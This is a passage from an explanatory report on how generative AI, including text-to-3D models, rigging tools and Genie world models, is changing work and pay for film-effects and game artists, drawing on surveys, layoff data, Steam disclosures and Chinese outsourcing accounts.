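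For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) questioned 378 professional artists, including illustrators, graphic designers, animators, concept artists and tattoo artists. They recruited them between October 2025 and January 2026. They found 35 through a convention or artists they trusted. The other 343 came from online communities and first had to show a portfolio or other proof of their profession. Of the 372 who gave a location, 218 lived in the United States.

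Generative AI had disrupted the employment or business of 61% of respondents. It had lowered the income of 54%, while 43% reported no clear effect. Three-quarters said their jobs or clients had become less secure, and 90% saw fewer opportunities to earn. A third had shorter deadlines. One respondent, an art director who also does concept and 3D work, reported being fired.

These percentages probably overstate the effect on visual artists as a whole. The invitation said the survey was about AI's impact on the workplace, which would attract people with a grievance, as the researchers acknowledge. Much of the recruitment spread through the first author's social network, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. Artists who had already left the profession were less likely to see the invitation, which creates some bias in the other direction.

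Respondents may also be wrong about the cause. An illustrator knows that a client has stopped calling, but usually not whether the client now uses an image generator or has a smaller budget. The survey is good evidence that many working artists have lost income they attribute to AI, but it can't show what percentage of film-effects artists have, because its results combine them with people in many other kinds of work.

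### The reasons employers give

Employers seldom give a clear answer either. Disney reportedly asked managers in November 2026 to cut annual costs by 20%, partly through layoffs (Lang (2026), in *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming*). Pixar had been among the divisions hit hardest in July, during the third major round of cuts under Disney's new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro (Lang (2026), in *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift*). That target gives managers a reason to try AI tools, but they can also meet it by making fewer films. In games, Ubisoft laid off 166 people and opened a generative AI studio in the same month (Shanklin (2026), in *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*), but that doesn't establish that one led to the other.

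Sony didn't mention AI in its explanation for Pixomondo, and the reported reasons for the cuts in Quebec didn't include it either. But stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A vendor that needs the trust of artists and clients has an incentive not to announce that software has replaced its staff, while a company trying to attract investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway.

Seven executives from effects and animation companies discussed jobs at a conference in Turin in October 2026. Shawn Walsh of Cinesite said artists would be needed "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition to whatever comes next (Lang 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). This is a modest assurance because it covers work during the transition but not how many people the industry will employ afterward.

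### Four official projections

The bureau projected growth of 8% for special effects artists and animators for 2022–32, a figure that CareerFitter's *Special Effects Artist or Animator* repeats. The bureau has lowered its ten-year outlook for the occupation every year since.

| Period | Projected change in jobs | Average openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | +8% | 9,400 |
| 2023–33 | +4% | 6,700 |
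| 2024–34 | +1.6% | 5,000 |
| 2025–35 | −0.2% (100 jobs) | 4,200 |

Each projection starts from a new employment count, so new entrants face both slower growth and a smaller occupation. Openings have more than halved, partly because there are fewer workers to replace.

The latest projection assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, with conservative adjustments where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Projections*, 2026). It is therefore not a prediction that AI will leave these jobs unaffected. The bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology progresses much faster. It also assumes full employment in the final year and describes the result as a scenario, not a forecast.

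The bureau is sensibly cautious, since past technologies usually changed occupations gradually. Each job combines many tasks, and employers need time to reorganise them. Effects vendors may be able to reorganise faster than most employers because they assemble a new team for each project.

### Separating AI's share from the other causes

Vendors already have much of the information needed to measure AI's effect, because they price their work by the hour. The total can be divided into two parts:

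*total hours = number of shots × hours per shot*

Strikes and cuts by streaming companies reduce the number of shots. Automation reduces the hours each shot takes. Suppose a vendor made 1,000 shots at 40 hours each in 2022 and now makes 800 at 30 hours each. Its total has fallen by 40%, from 40,000 hours to 24,000. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so that each part gets a definite share:

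*ln(24,000 ÷ 40,000) = ln(800 ÷ 1,000) + ln(30 ÷ 40)*

*−0.51 = −0.22 − 0.29*

Fewer shots account for about 44% of the decline, and faster work for about 56%. This split assumes the shots are of similar difficulty, since a vendor that switches from creating dragons to erasing pylons will also record fewer hours per shot. Better conventional software could also explain part of the fall in hours. AI could affect the number of shots too, because studios may order more when the price falls, or generate some themselves and order fewer.

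Comparing departments would help separate the remaining causes. A strike or a cut to tax credits should reduce work for animators and roto artists at about the same rate. If a vendor's animation hours fall by 20% and its roto hours by 50%, the 30-point difference needs an explanation specific to roto. That could be software or a new subcontractor in India, so the comparison has to include the subcontractor's hours.

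Few vendors will publish their timesheets, because rivals could see how they bid. Governments can collect the figures more easily, since they refund part of what productions spend on effects and can ask for accounts in return. Britain's tax credit already covers both artists' work and the use of AI to make images. If the tax authority published spending on each, along with the number of shots, researchers could see whether spending on artists was falling while the volume of effects held steady.

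## What text-to-3D models and generated worlds can do for games

Text-to-3D models generate objects that a game engine can draw from any angle, so they compete more directly with game artists than video models do. World models could make those objects unnecessary, because they generate each frame during play. In late 2026, text-to-3D models can do much of the modelling and texturing for a simple prop, but world models can't yet run a game that a studio could sell.

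### From a picture to a 3D surface

The best-known early method was DreamFusion, which Poole, Jain, Barron and Mildenhall released in 2022. It started with a shapeless 3D blob and rendered it from a random direction. The software then used a text-to-image model to calculate how the picture should change to match a description such as "a lizard in armour", and adjusted the blob accordingly. Thousands of rounds from different directions turned the blob into a lizard. One object could take more than an hour, and because each round used a single view, an animal sometimes ended up with a face on both sides of its head.

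Current systems generate the shape directly. Some, such as *Block3D* (2026), start from text, while others start from a picture that an artist can draw or generate. *AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that turns one picture into a textured object in about 30 seconds on three high-end graphics processors.

The system stores a shape as 4,096 groups of 64 numbers, or about 262,000 numbers. An encoder produces these from points on the surface of an existing 3D model, and a decoder turns them into a signed distance function. This function gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface, negative if the point is inside the object. Another network learns to generate the numbers by diffusion, as video models do, guided by the picture.

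To make a new object, the software starts from noise, generates the numbers and calculates the distance to the surface from points on a grid. Where the sign of that distance changes between two neighbouring points, the surface must pass between them, so the software places polygons there. To add detail, it repeats the process with four times as many groups of numbers, each tied to a spot on the rough surface. The result has about a million polygons.

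A separate diffusion model colours the object by generating ten images of it at once, eight from around it, one from above and one from below. The software projects these images onto the surface and fills any spots they missed, such as the inside of a leg joint, with nearby colours.

The team saved time partly by cutting the number of diffusion steps used to generate the shape from 120 to 30. In blind comparisons of 200 pairs, people preferred the slower version's output 33% of the time and the faster version's 31%, and otherwise rated the two as similar. Four commercial systems took 100 to 180 seconds on their websites. If each lizard takes 30 seconds, an artist can try twenty in ten minutes and keep the best.

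### A six-legged lizard in Unreal

Suppose a studio generates a six-legged lizard in metal armour for a game made in Unreal. Twenty lizards straight from the generator would add 20 million polygons to every frame, and at 60 frames a second the engine has only 16.7 milliseconds to draw each frame.

Meta's software reduces the number by merging neighbouring corners of the mesh, starting with the merges that change the shape least. It scores each possible merge by how far the new corner would lie from the flat faces around the old ones:

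*error = sum of (distance from the new corner to each old face's plane)²*

This takes under a second and reduces the lizard to between 5,000 and 23,000 polygons, the range Wang and colleagues used in their tests. Twenty lizards at 23,000 polygons each make 460,000. If only the four closest to the player use 23,000 and the other sixteen use 5,000, the total is 172,000. Unreal can draw much denser scenery by choosing the level of detail automatically, so these limits matter less for a rock on a powerful console than for a moving creature on a phone.

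To make up for the lost detail, the software records which way the original surface faced at each point in a normal map. The engine uses those directions to calculate the lighting, so the lizard's scales still look raised although the polygons under them are flat. The recorded directions were off by 9.4 degrees on average at 5,000 polygons and by 6.5 degrees at 10,000. A normal map can't change the outline, so the spines on the lizard's back may look blocky against the sky.

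| Step | Time in Meta's system | Work left for an artist |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed shape | 7 seconds | Choosing a result, correcting the anatomy |
| Removing polygons | 1 second | Rebuilding the areas that bend |
| Flattening the surface so that a texture fits it (UV map) | 2.6 seconds | Moving visible seams |
| Normal map | 0.3 seconds | Usually little |
| Colour | 18 seconds | Adding materials that respond to light |
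| Skeleton and weights | Not included | Correcting an automatic rig |
| Simpler versions, collision shapes | Not included | Checking what the engine generates |
| Movement | Not included | Most of the animation |

Merging corners by this rule preserves the shape but doesn't account for movement. An artist who builds a knee by hand runs rings of polygons around it so the surface folds evenly when the leg bends. In the simplified mesh, the triangles are wherever they best fit the standing pose. Newer methods generate an orderly arrangement of polygons directly, but Wang and colleagues' system doesn't use them. This hardly matters for a barrel, but an artist may need to rebuild the mesh for a main character. The team's blind tests of its faster sampling and its UV maps measured how an object looked, and an animator would also want to see how a character's mesh folds when its knee bends.

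Meta's system outputs plain colour mixed with some soft shading, which doesn't change when the light in the game moves. It leaves out reflections, so the lizard's armour won't gleam as the creature turns. Wang and colleagues chose this to suit phones, and it isn't a general limit of the technology. The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) lists several methods, including Material Anything and MaterialMVP, that generate physically based materials. These record properties such as how rough or metallic a surface is, which the engine needs to calculate reflections.

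The armour is also hard to remove. The distance function describes the outside of one solid, so the lizard and its breastplate come out fused. The software then checks the model from 512 viewpoints and deletes any polygons that aren't visible from outside. If players can knock the breastplate off, an artist has to cut it free and model the skin underneath. Other research models generate an object in separate parts, which would help if the divisions fall where the developers need them.

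Unreal can generate simpler versions of a mesh for viewing at a distance and fit simple collision shapes around a creature's limbs. A designer still has to decide whether a sword that touches the tip of the tail counts as a hit.

### Joints, weights and a twisted leg

A rig consists of a skeleton and a set of weights, which determine how far each joint moves each corner of the mesh. In the standard method, a corner that two joints share moves to a weighted average:

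*new position = w × (position if it followed joint 1) + (1 − w) × (position if it followed joint 2)*

Badly chosen weights distort the shape. Suppose the lizard's lower leg twists by an angle *θ* while the upper leg stays still, and the corners between them follow both joints equally. Averaging the two positions pulls each corner towards the leg's central axis, to cos(*θ*/2) of its original distance from it. At 90 degrees the leg narrows to 71% of its thickness, and at 180 degrees it shrinks to a point, like the twisted end of a sweet wrapper. Riggers avoid this by spreading the twist over a longer stretch of the leg or adding joints. According to *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (2026), a survey of methods for making production-ready 3D objects, the same fault tends to appear when software gives a long skirt or coat the weights of the body underneath. The survey calls rigging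 the "ultimate hurdle" in making production-ready objects.

Software has been able to fit a ready-made skeleton to a mesh since the Pinocchio system in 2007. Many later methods were designed for human-like characters, so a six-legged lizard needs a more flexible one. According to *AniGen* (2026), UniRig (2025) was one of the first systems to rig arbitrary shapes with a single model. UniRig builds the skeleton piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word.

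Several systems from 2026 try to fill the remaining gaps in rigging. *Skin Tokens* (2026) predicts the skeleton and weights together, since each depends on the other. *ViP-Rig* (2026) lets an artist draw a flat skeleton to show where the joints and branches should go, then revise it. This gives riggers the kind of control that film artists want from video models. *AniGen* generates the creature, its skeleton and its weights together, and *Rigel3D* (2026) also aims to produce objects that are ready to animate. If this approach works reliably, rigging will no longer be a separate step.

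Claims that a method can rig anything deserve caution. The survey presents RigNet, a 2020 system, as a way to rig monsters and other unusual bodies, but *AniGen* describes it as limited to templates and characters standing with their arms out. A studio would learn more by counting the hours its riggers spend correcting the results.

Even a perfectly rigged character still has to be animated. A studio can reuse recorded human movements for a two-legged character, but a creature with six legs needs its own animations for walking, attacking and falling. Training a model to produce them may be difficult because examples are scarce. Only about 3% of the objects in one stage of Meta's data came with animation, and Meta kept only still poses from those.

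### Fire that stays adjustable

Fire, fountains and magic in games are usually particle systems. The engine emits and moves many small images according to settings such as emission rate, speed and lifetime. An artist who wants an "angry" fire has to work out which of these settings to change.

*Elemental Alchemist* (Monteiro, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental tool built at Autodesk that translates such requests into settings. The user types a description or sketches on the scene, and a language model creates sliders on three levels: broad ideas such as vibrancy at the top, attributes such as the timing of bursts in the middle, and the engine's own settings at the bottom. Moving a slider on one level moves the linked sliders on the others. Because the AI changes settings instead of generating the picture, an artist can still adjust the fire afterwards without altering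 anything else in the scene.

The links between sliders are approximate. The number of particles on screen is roughly:

*particles = emission rate × lifetime*

A fire that emits 200 particles a second, each lasting two seconds, contains 400 particles at any moment. Raising both settings by half gives 300 × 3 = 900. The tool calculates the effect of each linked setting separately and adds the results, which would give 800. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that this simple sum doesn't capture how dense such an effect becomes. In a game, the extra particles also take up part of the 16.7 milliseconds available for each frame at 60 frames per second, so someone has to check that a more intense fire doesn't slow the game down.

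Ten people with no effects experience made and edited 30 effects with the tool, using 154 prompts. They mostly used the middle level of sliders. They rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.5 out of 5. Five effects professionals, with 19 years' experience on average, then tried the tool on a fountain effect for 15 minutes. They liked seeing only the settings that mattered. Some already built simplified control panels by hand and saw the tool as a way to automate that job. They also thought people without technical knowledge could try options themselves, which would leave fewer rough versions for effects artists to make.

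The professionals asked for saved setups, keyframes, physically accurate settings and far more particles. One said it was too easy to override earlier settings, and others wanted to lock finished ones. The tool covers five effects (fire, fountains, fireworks, bubbles and trails) and runs on a simple web engine, so a studio couldn't use it in an Unreal or Unity game as it stands. All five professionals came from Autodesk itself. The study is good evidence that people can learn such an interface quickly, but it didn't time the professionals against their usual tools, so it can't show how many hours an experienced artist would save.

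### Worlds without objects

A world model generates each frame from the recent frames and the player's latest key press, without using meshes, rigs or particles. When the player turns back to a street they have already seen, the model has to generate it again and may not reproduce it accurately.

Worlds generated by Google's world model Genie 2 lasted 10 to 20 seconds, while those from Genie 3, announced in August 2025, ran for several minutes at 720p, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3's memory of the player's actions went back about one minute (PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here*). *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the next version to subscribers on 18 November 2026, and developers got access a day later (Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Genie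 4 adds sound, including speech, and lets users change the weather or add characters during play.

Google DeepMind's newer world model, Genie 4, allows shorter sessions than the older Genie 3, which now runs for up to three minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the current limit as about a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects can shift or drift, especially later in a session. *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on Google's documents and the trade press, says that objects stay most consistent for the first 45 to 90 seconds and that the service stops at 120.

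| | Genie 4 | Typical 60-frame console game |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 720p, 24 frames a second | 1080p to 4K, 60 frames a second |
| Response to a key | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | About 0.1 seconds or less |
| Session | 120 seconds, no return afterwards | Hours, with saved games |
| Several players in one world | Still a research problem | Routine |
| Cost of generating the picture | About $363 an hour for each player | Little, because the player's own machine draws it |

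The delay alone rules out many kinds of game, though slow exploration would suffer less. Even on a fast connection, a player's dodge takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to appear on screen, and in that time a lizard charging at five metres a second covers between one and two and a half metres. If a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to reach Google's servers and return, the controls stutter badly. Only American data centres offer the service.

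### Rules, saved games and the bill

World models would still have trouble enforcing rules even if they responded faster and produced sharper pictures. A conventional game stores the lizard's health as a number, so a sword that takes 15 points from 100 leaves 85 every time, for every player. In a world model, the wound is part of a picture, and nothing guarantees that a lizard will need the same number of blows tomorrow. Even showing the score is difficult, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only if the user included it in the opening description.

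A saved game records these numbers and positions. Genie 4 builds no lasting 3D scene, and a player can't re-enter a session once it has ended. Multiplayer games need the same kind of record, because each player's machine needs the lizard's position to draw it from that player's viewpoint. Google DeepMind says that modelling several users in a shared environment is still a research challenge.

A more plausible design would keep a conventional program for the rules and use the model only for the images. The program would track the lizard's health and position and perhaps give it a plain grey body and a skeleton, and the model would add scales, armour and light. Texture and lighting artists would lose the most work, but the game would still need designers and programmers. Google has shown a simple version for robots, in which a Gemini model plans a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption.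 But a typed change takes one to two seconds to appear, and Genie 4 doesn't accept live video, so a game can't yet send it a moving grey lizard to add detail to.

The price is a further obstacle. Google charges for 240 tokens (units of output) per frame, at $17.50 per million:

*24 frames × 240 tokens × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.10 a second*

That comes to $6.05 a minute, or about $7,300 for a player who takes 20 hours to finish a game. For the price of a $70 game to cover 20 hours, the charge would have to fall about a hundredfold. That would take 13 successive cuts of 30%, the size of the cut Google made to its video price with Omni 1.2 Flash. A model that ran on the player's own machine would avoid the charge. Player numbers are also limited for now, because even Google's highest listed tier allows a developer only ten sessions at once, according to 凤凰网.

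The same price is low for testing ideas. A designer can walk through a proposed swamp for 90 seconds for about $9 before anyone has built it, and Google suggests using Genie 4 for prototypes. Such walkthroughs could replace some concept art and rough test levels. If the studio likes the swamp, artists still have to build it from scratch, because the session produces a video, not objects they can import into Unreal.

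## How game studios have used generative tools and what has happened to game artists

Games use many 2D images, such as character portraits, card art, loading screens and posters. Studios could generate these several years before text-to-3D models could make a usable mesh, so game illustrators faced competition from AI earlier than most film-effects artists. The strongest reports of lost work come from Chinese companies that draw game art for other studios. Studios worldwide have cut tens of thousands of jobs since 2022, mostly in North America, but there is little evidence that AI caused many of the job cuts among artists there.

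### What the developer surveys count

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people in the game industry each year about whether they use generative AI at work and what they think of it.

| Survey | Respondents | Use it at work | Say it harms the industry | Say it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 3,000 | 31% | 18% | 21% |
| 2025 | Over 3,000 | 36% | 30% | 13% |
| 2026 | Over 2,300 | 36% | 52% | 7% |

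The 2024 usage figure comes from the software vendor Ziva, and most of the other figures come from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). GDC advises against comparing its 2026 results closely with earlier years because the survey reached more marketers, investors and support staff. Executives and business staff have a better opinion of AI than artists do, so including more of them probably made the decline in opinion of AI look smaller than it was. Among visual and technical artists, 64% said generative AI was harming the industry, a higher share than in any other large group.

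Game workers who use generative AI usually use it as a chatbot. Of the respondents who used the tools in 2026, 81% did so for research or brainstorming and 47% for emails and similar chores. Only 19% generated assets, or about 7% of all respondents. The true share may be higher, since some people hide their use. One designer told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash."

### One new game in ten, or one in three

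Steam, the main store for PC games, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose AI-generated content on a game's page. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) found these disclosures on 10.3% of games released in 2025. Ichiro Lambe of Totally Human Media had found them on about 20% of games released in the first half of that year, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). The 10.3% figure is probably too low, because Bazzaz and Cooper worked from a list of 5,970 games with disclosures, and Lambe had already counted 7,818 by July 2025.

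The share of new Steam games labelled as using AI has since risen to roughly one in three, according to *Three years of AI on Steam* (fragwyz, 2026), which checked all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. The study's monthly averages, about 530 labelled games and 1,320 others, give 29%.

A game can carry Steam's AI label for containing one generated painting or for being made almost entirely by AI. In Lambe's count, 60% of the disclosed use was for visual assets such as backgrounds and models (Insider Gaming's *Nearly 20% Of New Steam Games In 2025 Use Generative AI* (2025)). Among labelled games with significant revenue, 22% added the label after release, many of them around when Steam's owner, Valve, rewrote its rules in January 2026.

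The labels are weak evidence of displacement. Releases without a label rose from about 1,030 a month to 1,320 over the three years, so the labelled games were in addition to the others. Many makers of labelled games could not have paid an artist anyway. fragwyz roughly estimates that the median game with at least one review earns about $300.

### Reference pictures, backgrounds and characters

Game companies seldom distinguish between using AI for planning material and using it for what players see. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) reviewed the 2025 half-year reports of 23 listed Chinese game companies. Most of the companies said they used AI, for purposes ranging from assets to customer support.

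Guo and Wen (2025) interviewed nine people in the Chinese game industry between 2023 and 2025 for *“Covertly Using” Generative AI in China’s Gaming Industry*. Designers and clients commonly generated a picture to show an artist what they wanted, and the artist then drew the final version. Studios used generated backgrounds after retouching them, but avoided generating characters and skins (alternative costumes) because players pay for those and inspect them closely. Small companies that make simple web games worried less about complaints and used generated drawings more directly.

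Concept artists can lose work even when a studio keeps generated pictures out of the finished game. If a designer generates twenty versions of a swamp monster and picks one, the illustrator still paints the monster, but a concept artist may have lost the days of sketching that used to come first. Using AI doesn't always save time, however. Some interviewees said that finishing a picture entirely with AI took longer than drawing it because each correction made the result stranger, though two others blamed poor prompts.

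Placeholders can also reach players by accident. The French studio Sandfall Interactive left some generated placeholder textures in *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* when it launched in April 2025 and replaced them within days. The Indie Game Awards still withdrew two prizes from the game that December over the studio's use of generative AI.

### How individual studios have used the tools

Activision, one of the largest game publishers, has released generated art in *Call of Duty*. In December 2024, players complained about a loading screen on which a zombie Santa appeared to have six fingers. The game's Steam page later disclosed that the team uses generative AI to help develop some in-game assets, without specifying which ones or how much artists changed them. Large publishers' disclosures often say only that AI "may have been used", according to fragwyz. The example shows that a large publisher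 will sell generated art, but not that fewer artists worked on the game.

The Chinese company Gala Sports reorganised itself around AI in 2023, making managers study machine learning and offering employees bounties of $7,000, Fortune (2023) reported. Illustration was an obvious target because generated pictures were much cheaper. According to the same article, a character picture that cost a Japanese studio at least ¥100,000 to outsource was available from the generator Crypko for ¥980 plus a monthly fee of ¥4,980, or about ¥1,500 per picture at ten pictures a month. A human artist still had to finish the picture, and Fortune did not report how long that took.

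*Whispers from the Star*, a game released in August 2025, needed generative AI because the player guides a stranded astronaut through open-ended conversations that writers could not script in advance. The game is a poor example of what a small team can afford, since its developer, the startup Anuttacon, belongs to a co-founder of the large developer miHoYo. It also uses AI for dialogue, which has little to do with artists. Cheaper art matters more for the "mini-games" that people play inside the Chinese app WeChat. Liu (2024), in *The unseen creators*, describes one with an armour system, varied enemies and dramatic effects, and writes that AI makes such games faster and cheaper to produce.

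Players can also get angry at individual artists. After Chinese players complained about AI-generated game art in 2023, an illustrator promised to draw future pictures on stream and asked fans not to blame the developers, according to Kotaku Australia.

### How much players punish generated art

Bazzaz and Cooper compared reviews of games labelled as using AI with reviews of games that players had tagged as procedurally generated, meaning that conventional rule-based software builds their levels or worlds. Of 166,745 reviews in the AI group, 68.4% recommended the game, compared with 86.3% in the procedural group. A gap remained after they controlled for whether a game was free or unfinished and how long each reviewer had played.

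Open anger about AI explains little of this gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews in the AI group mention AI, and about half of those recommend the game. Excluding all the reviews that mention AI would raise the recommendation rate only from 68.4% to 69.3%. The labelled games may simply be worse or cheaper, or players may dislike the pictures without knowing that AI made them.

The results also depend on which games are compared. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), Madanamootoo and Alla compared labelled games with Steam's ordinary catalogue. The median labelled game in their sample had 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools for planning games, so he benefits if players accept AI.

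Some of the players who do complain point to faults, such as extra fingers, robotic voices and unchecked translations. Others object on principle and vote against games they enjoyed. One wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) also found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of labelled games.

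Labelled games are also about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, according to fragwyz. Low budgets could explain much of that gap. Among labelled games, 72% of those that failed mentioned AI art, compared with 57% of those that succeeded. The successful games more often used AI for voices and translation. A studio with money at stake therefore has some reason to keep paying artists for the pictures that players notice.

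### Some 44,000 layoffs and the reasons for them

Madanamootoo and Alla cite estimates of 8,500 game-industry layoffs in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025, with 61% of them in North America. Another 4,600 had followed by mid-2026. These figures cover every occupation, but the number of effects artists and animators at US software publishers barely changed between 2022 and 2024.

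Estimated layoffs fell by 41% in 2025, but GDC's survey suggests that job losses rose. In the 2026 report, 17% of respondents said they had lost a job in the past 12 months, and 11% said they had lost one in the 12 months before that. The estimates may miss small cuts that no company announced. Older losses may also look smaller in the survey because some people who lost jobs then have since left the industry and no longer respond.

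The usual explanation for the layoffs starts with the pandemic, when people stuck at home bought more games and studios hired to meet the demand. Demand then cooled, and higher interest rates from 2022 made investors less willing to fund long projects. Studios that had borrowed or merged during the boom cancelled games and cut staff. GDC asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their companies had given, and let them choose up to three.

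| Reason the company gave | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Merger or acquisition | 6% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

The 6% for AI could be too low, since "restructuring" can describe almost anything. One of Guo and Wen's interviewees, a publishing manager, said Chinese companies would never name AI as the reason for layoffs because they keep their use of it secret. But the 6% also covers jobs that have nothing to do with art. Caixin Global reported that an Israeli studio laid off a quarter of its staff in 2025 after using AI to automate data analysis and integration.

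Some artists may also have lost their jobs indirectly because of AI. A programmer in India told GDC that investors were moving their money out of games and into generative AI. Jobs lost this way don't count as displacement in the strict sense, because no software has taken over the work.

### Chinese illustrators since 2023

Managers and artists in China have tied lost art jobs to AI much more directly. In April 2023, Wang Si, effects director at an outsourcing company, said the company had let go about 30% of its staff in three months (Liu and Liu, 2023, *Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over*). Many were "key animators", though the work the article describes is mainly drawing characters. Wang said that AI now did the first half of a drawing and artists polished the rest, and that half of the company's graphics needed no artist.

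Prices fell faster than the hours needed for the work. Another industry veteran told Liu and Liu that outsourcers used to charge at least 8,000 yuan to draw a character, and that AI could reduce this to about 2,000. If a character once took 40 hours and now takes 20, as Wang's estimate implies, the outsourcer's income falls from 200 yuan an hour to 100. Even if clients ordered twice as many characters and kept every artist busy, the company would earn half as much as before. The price and time estimates come from different companies, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how an outsourcer could fail while its artists were still busy.

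Other accounts from that spring were similar. In a Rest of World report summarised by Game World Observer, a recruiter said illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% in a year. Amber Yu, a freelancer who had earned $430 to $1,000 for a game poster, lost many of those commissions. According to Futurism, clients offered her a tenth of her old rate to correct generated pictures. An illustrator at an art outsourcing company said two people could now do the work of ten.

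The rival explanation for the layoffs is that China stopped licensing new games in 2021. Some artists told Liu and Liu that this was the real reason, and the recruiter also named causes besides AI. Chinese game revenue fell by about 10% in 2022, so many companies would have cut art budgets even without new software. But a shortage of licences can't explain why a client would pay less for each character or ask for corrections instead of drawings, and those changes point to AI.

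Reports of losses also continued after regulators resumed licensing in April 2022. An artist at a small outsourcing company told Guo and Wen that clients had turned to AI, and that the company had laid off more than half its employees and might go bankrupt. Two interviewees from other companies confirmed that studios now generated simple assets they used to outsource. This is the best evidence of displacement in games, because both the sellers and the buyers of the work describe the same change. However, it comes from a few anonymous people, and nobody has published a count of game illustrators in China before and after studios adopted AI.

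More recent Chinese data cover artists in general, not just those in games. Sangdan and Tang report in *In Depth* that demand for visual designers on the recruitment site Zhaopin was 21% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. They also interviewed an illustrator who worked faster after adopting AI, but his clients then demanded lower fees and shorter deadlines. His income fell and he was eventually laid off. Many of the workers they interviewed also blamed the weak economy.

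### Freelance postings and artists' earnings

Researchers outside China have mostly studied freelance markets, which react quickly because clients can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. Demirci and colleagues found that image generators reduced postings for image-creation work by 17%, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Their data covered 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 (The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*). Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic work lost jobs and income. Neither study was specific to games, and both examined models much weaker than today's.

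*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little sign that American artists more exposed to generative AI earned less up to 2023, and its results on employment are mixed. But it ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do, which is a poor guide to the effect of image models.

Most of the evidence about game artists comes from individual artists' accounts. In Creative Bloq's *How artists coped with the video game industry layoffs in 2025*, Sandra Duchiewicz, a freelance character and creature concept artist, described fewer projects, lower pay and more competition. Mass layoffs would have caused all three even without image generators.

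### Where games are more exposed than film

Games are more exposed than film where a single picture is the finished product. Like a film's concept art, a card illustration doesn't have to match a camera move or the next shot. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), a study of the Japanese art site Pixiv, suggests that this matters. After a major image generator launched, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted less, while comic artists, who must keep a character the same from panel to panel, were less affected. Film shots require similar consistency. The study measured uploads rather than paid jobs, but the same difference probably helps explain why game illustrators reported losses in 2023, when film vendors could not yet use generated video in finished shots.

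Outsourcing adds to the risk for artists in both film and games. A game studio can stop ordering portraits from a contractor as easily as a film vendor can stop sending rotoscoping work to India, and neither has to announce a layoff.

The artists who build and animate a game's 3D characters are better protected for now, because their work has to function while someone plays. Studios may also be slow to adapt. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, thinks they would need at least ten years to make the best use of existing AI, even if it stopped improving today (NYU Tandon's *Why the Game Industry Is Insulated from a Potential AI Crash*). But the Chinese outsourcers lost clients within months, so his estimate probably fits large productions better than single illustrations.

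Players are also more likely than film audiences to notice generated art. Steam discloses it before they buy, whereas streaming services don't normally label a series that contains a generated crowd. A viewer sees that crowd for a few seconds, but someone who has paid for a character's costume may look at it for a hundred hours and has more time to spot mistakes.

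## How copyright, union contracts and audiences affect adoption

A film studio may reject a generated shot that looks right and costs less because it doubts that it can own the images, fears a lawsuit over the model's training data, has made promises to a union, or worries about how viewers will react. These reasons protect effects artists only if the studio then pays an artist to make the shot. Often it can use a different model or send the work to another country instead.

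### Who owns a generated building collapse

American copyright covers only what a person creates. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) applied this rule to generative models and concluded that a written prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control to count as the author of the output, at least with the technology then available.

To show why prompting alone does not make someone an author, the US Copyright Office prompted an image model for a cat in glasses and a robe, with a pipe and a Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size or pose, so the model filled these in, and it added a stray human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The Office compared repeated prompting to "re-rolling the dice", so the 64 attempts behind each finished shot in the opening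 of *Hell Grind* would not by themselves make anyone its author.

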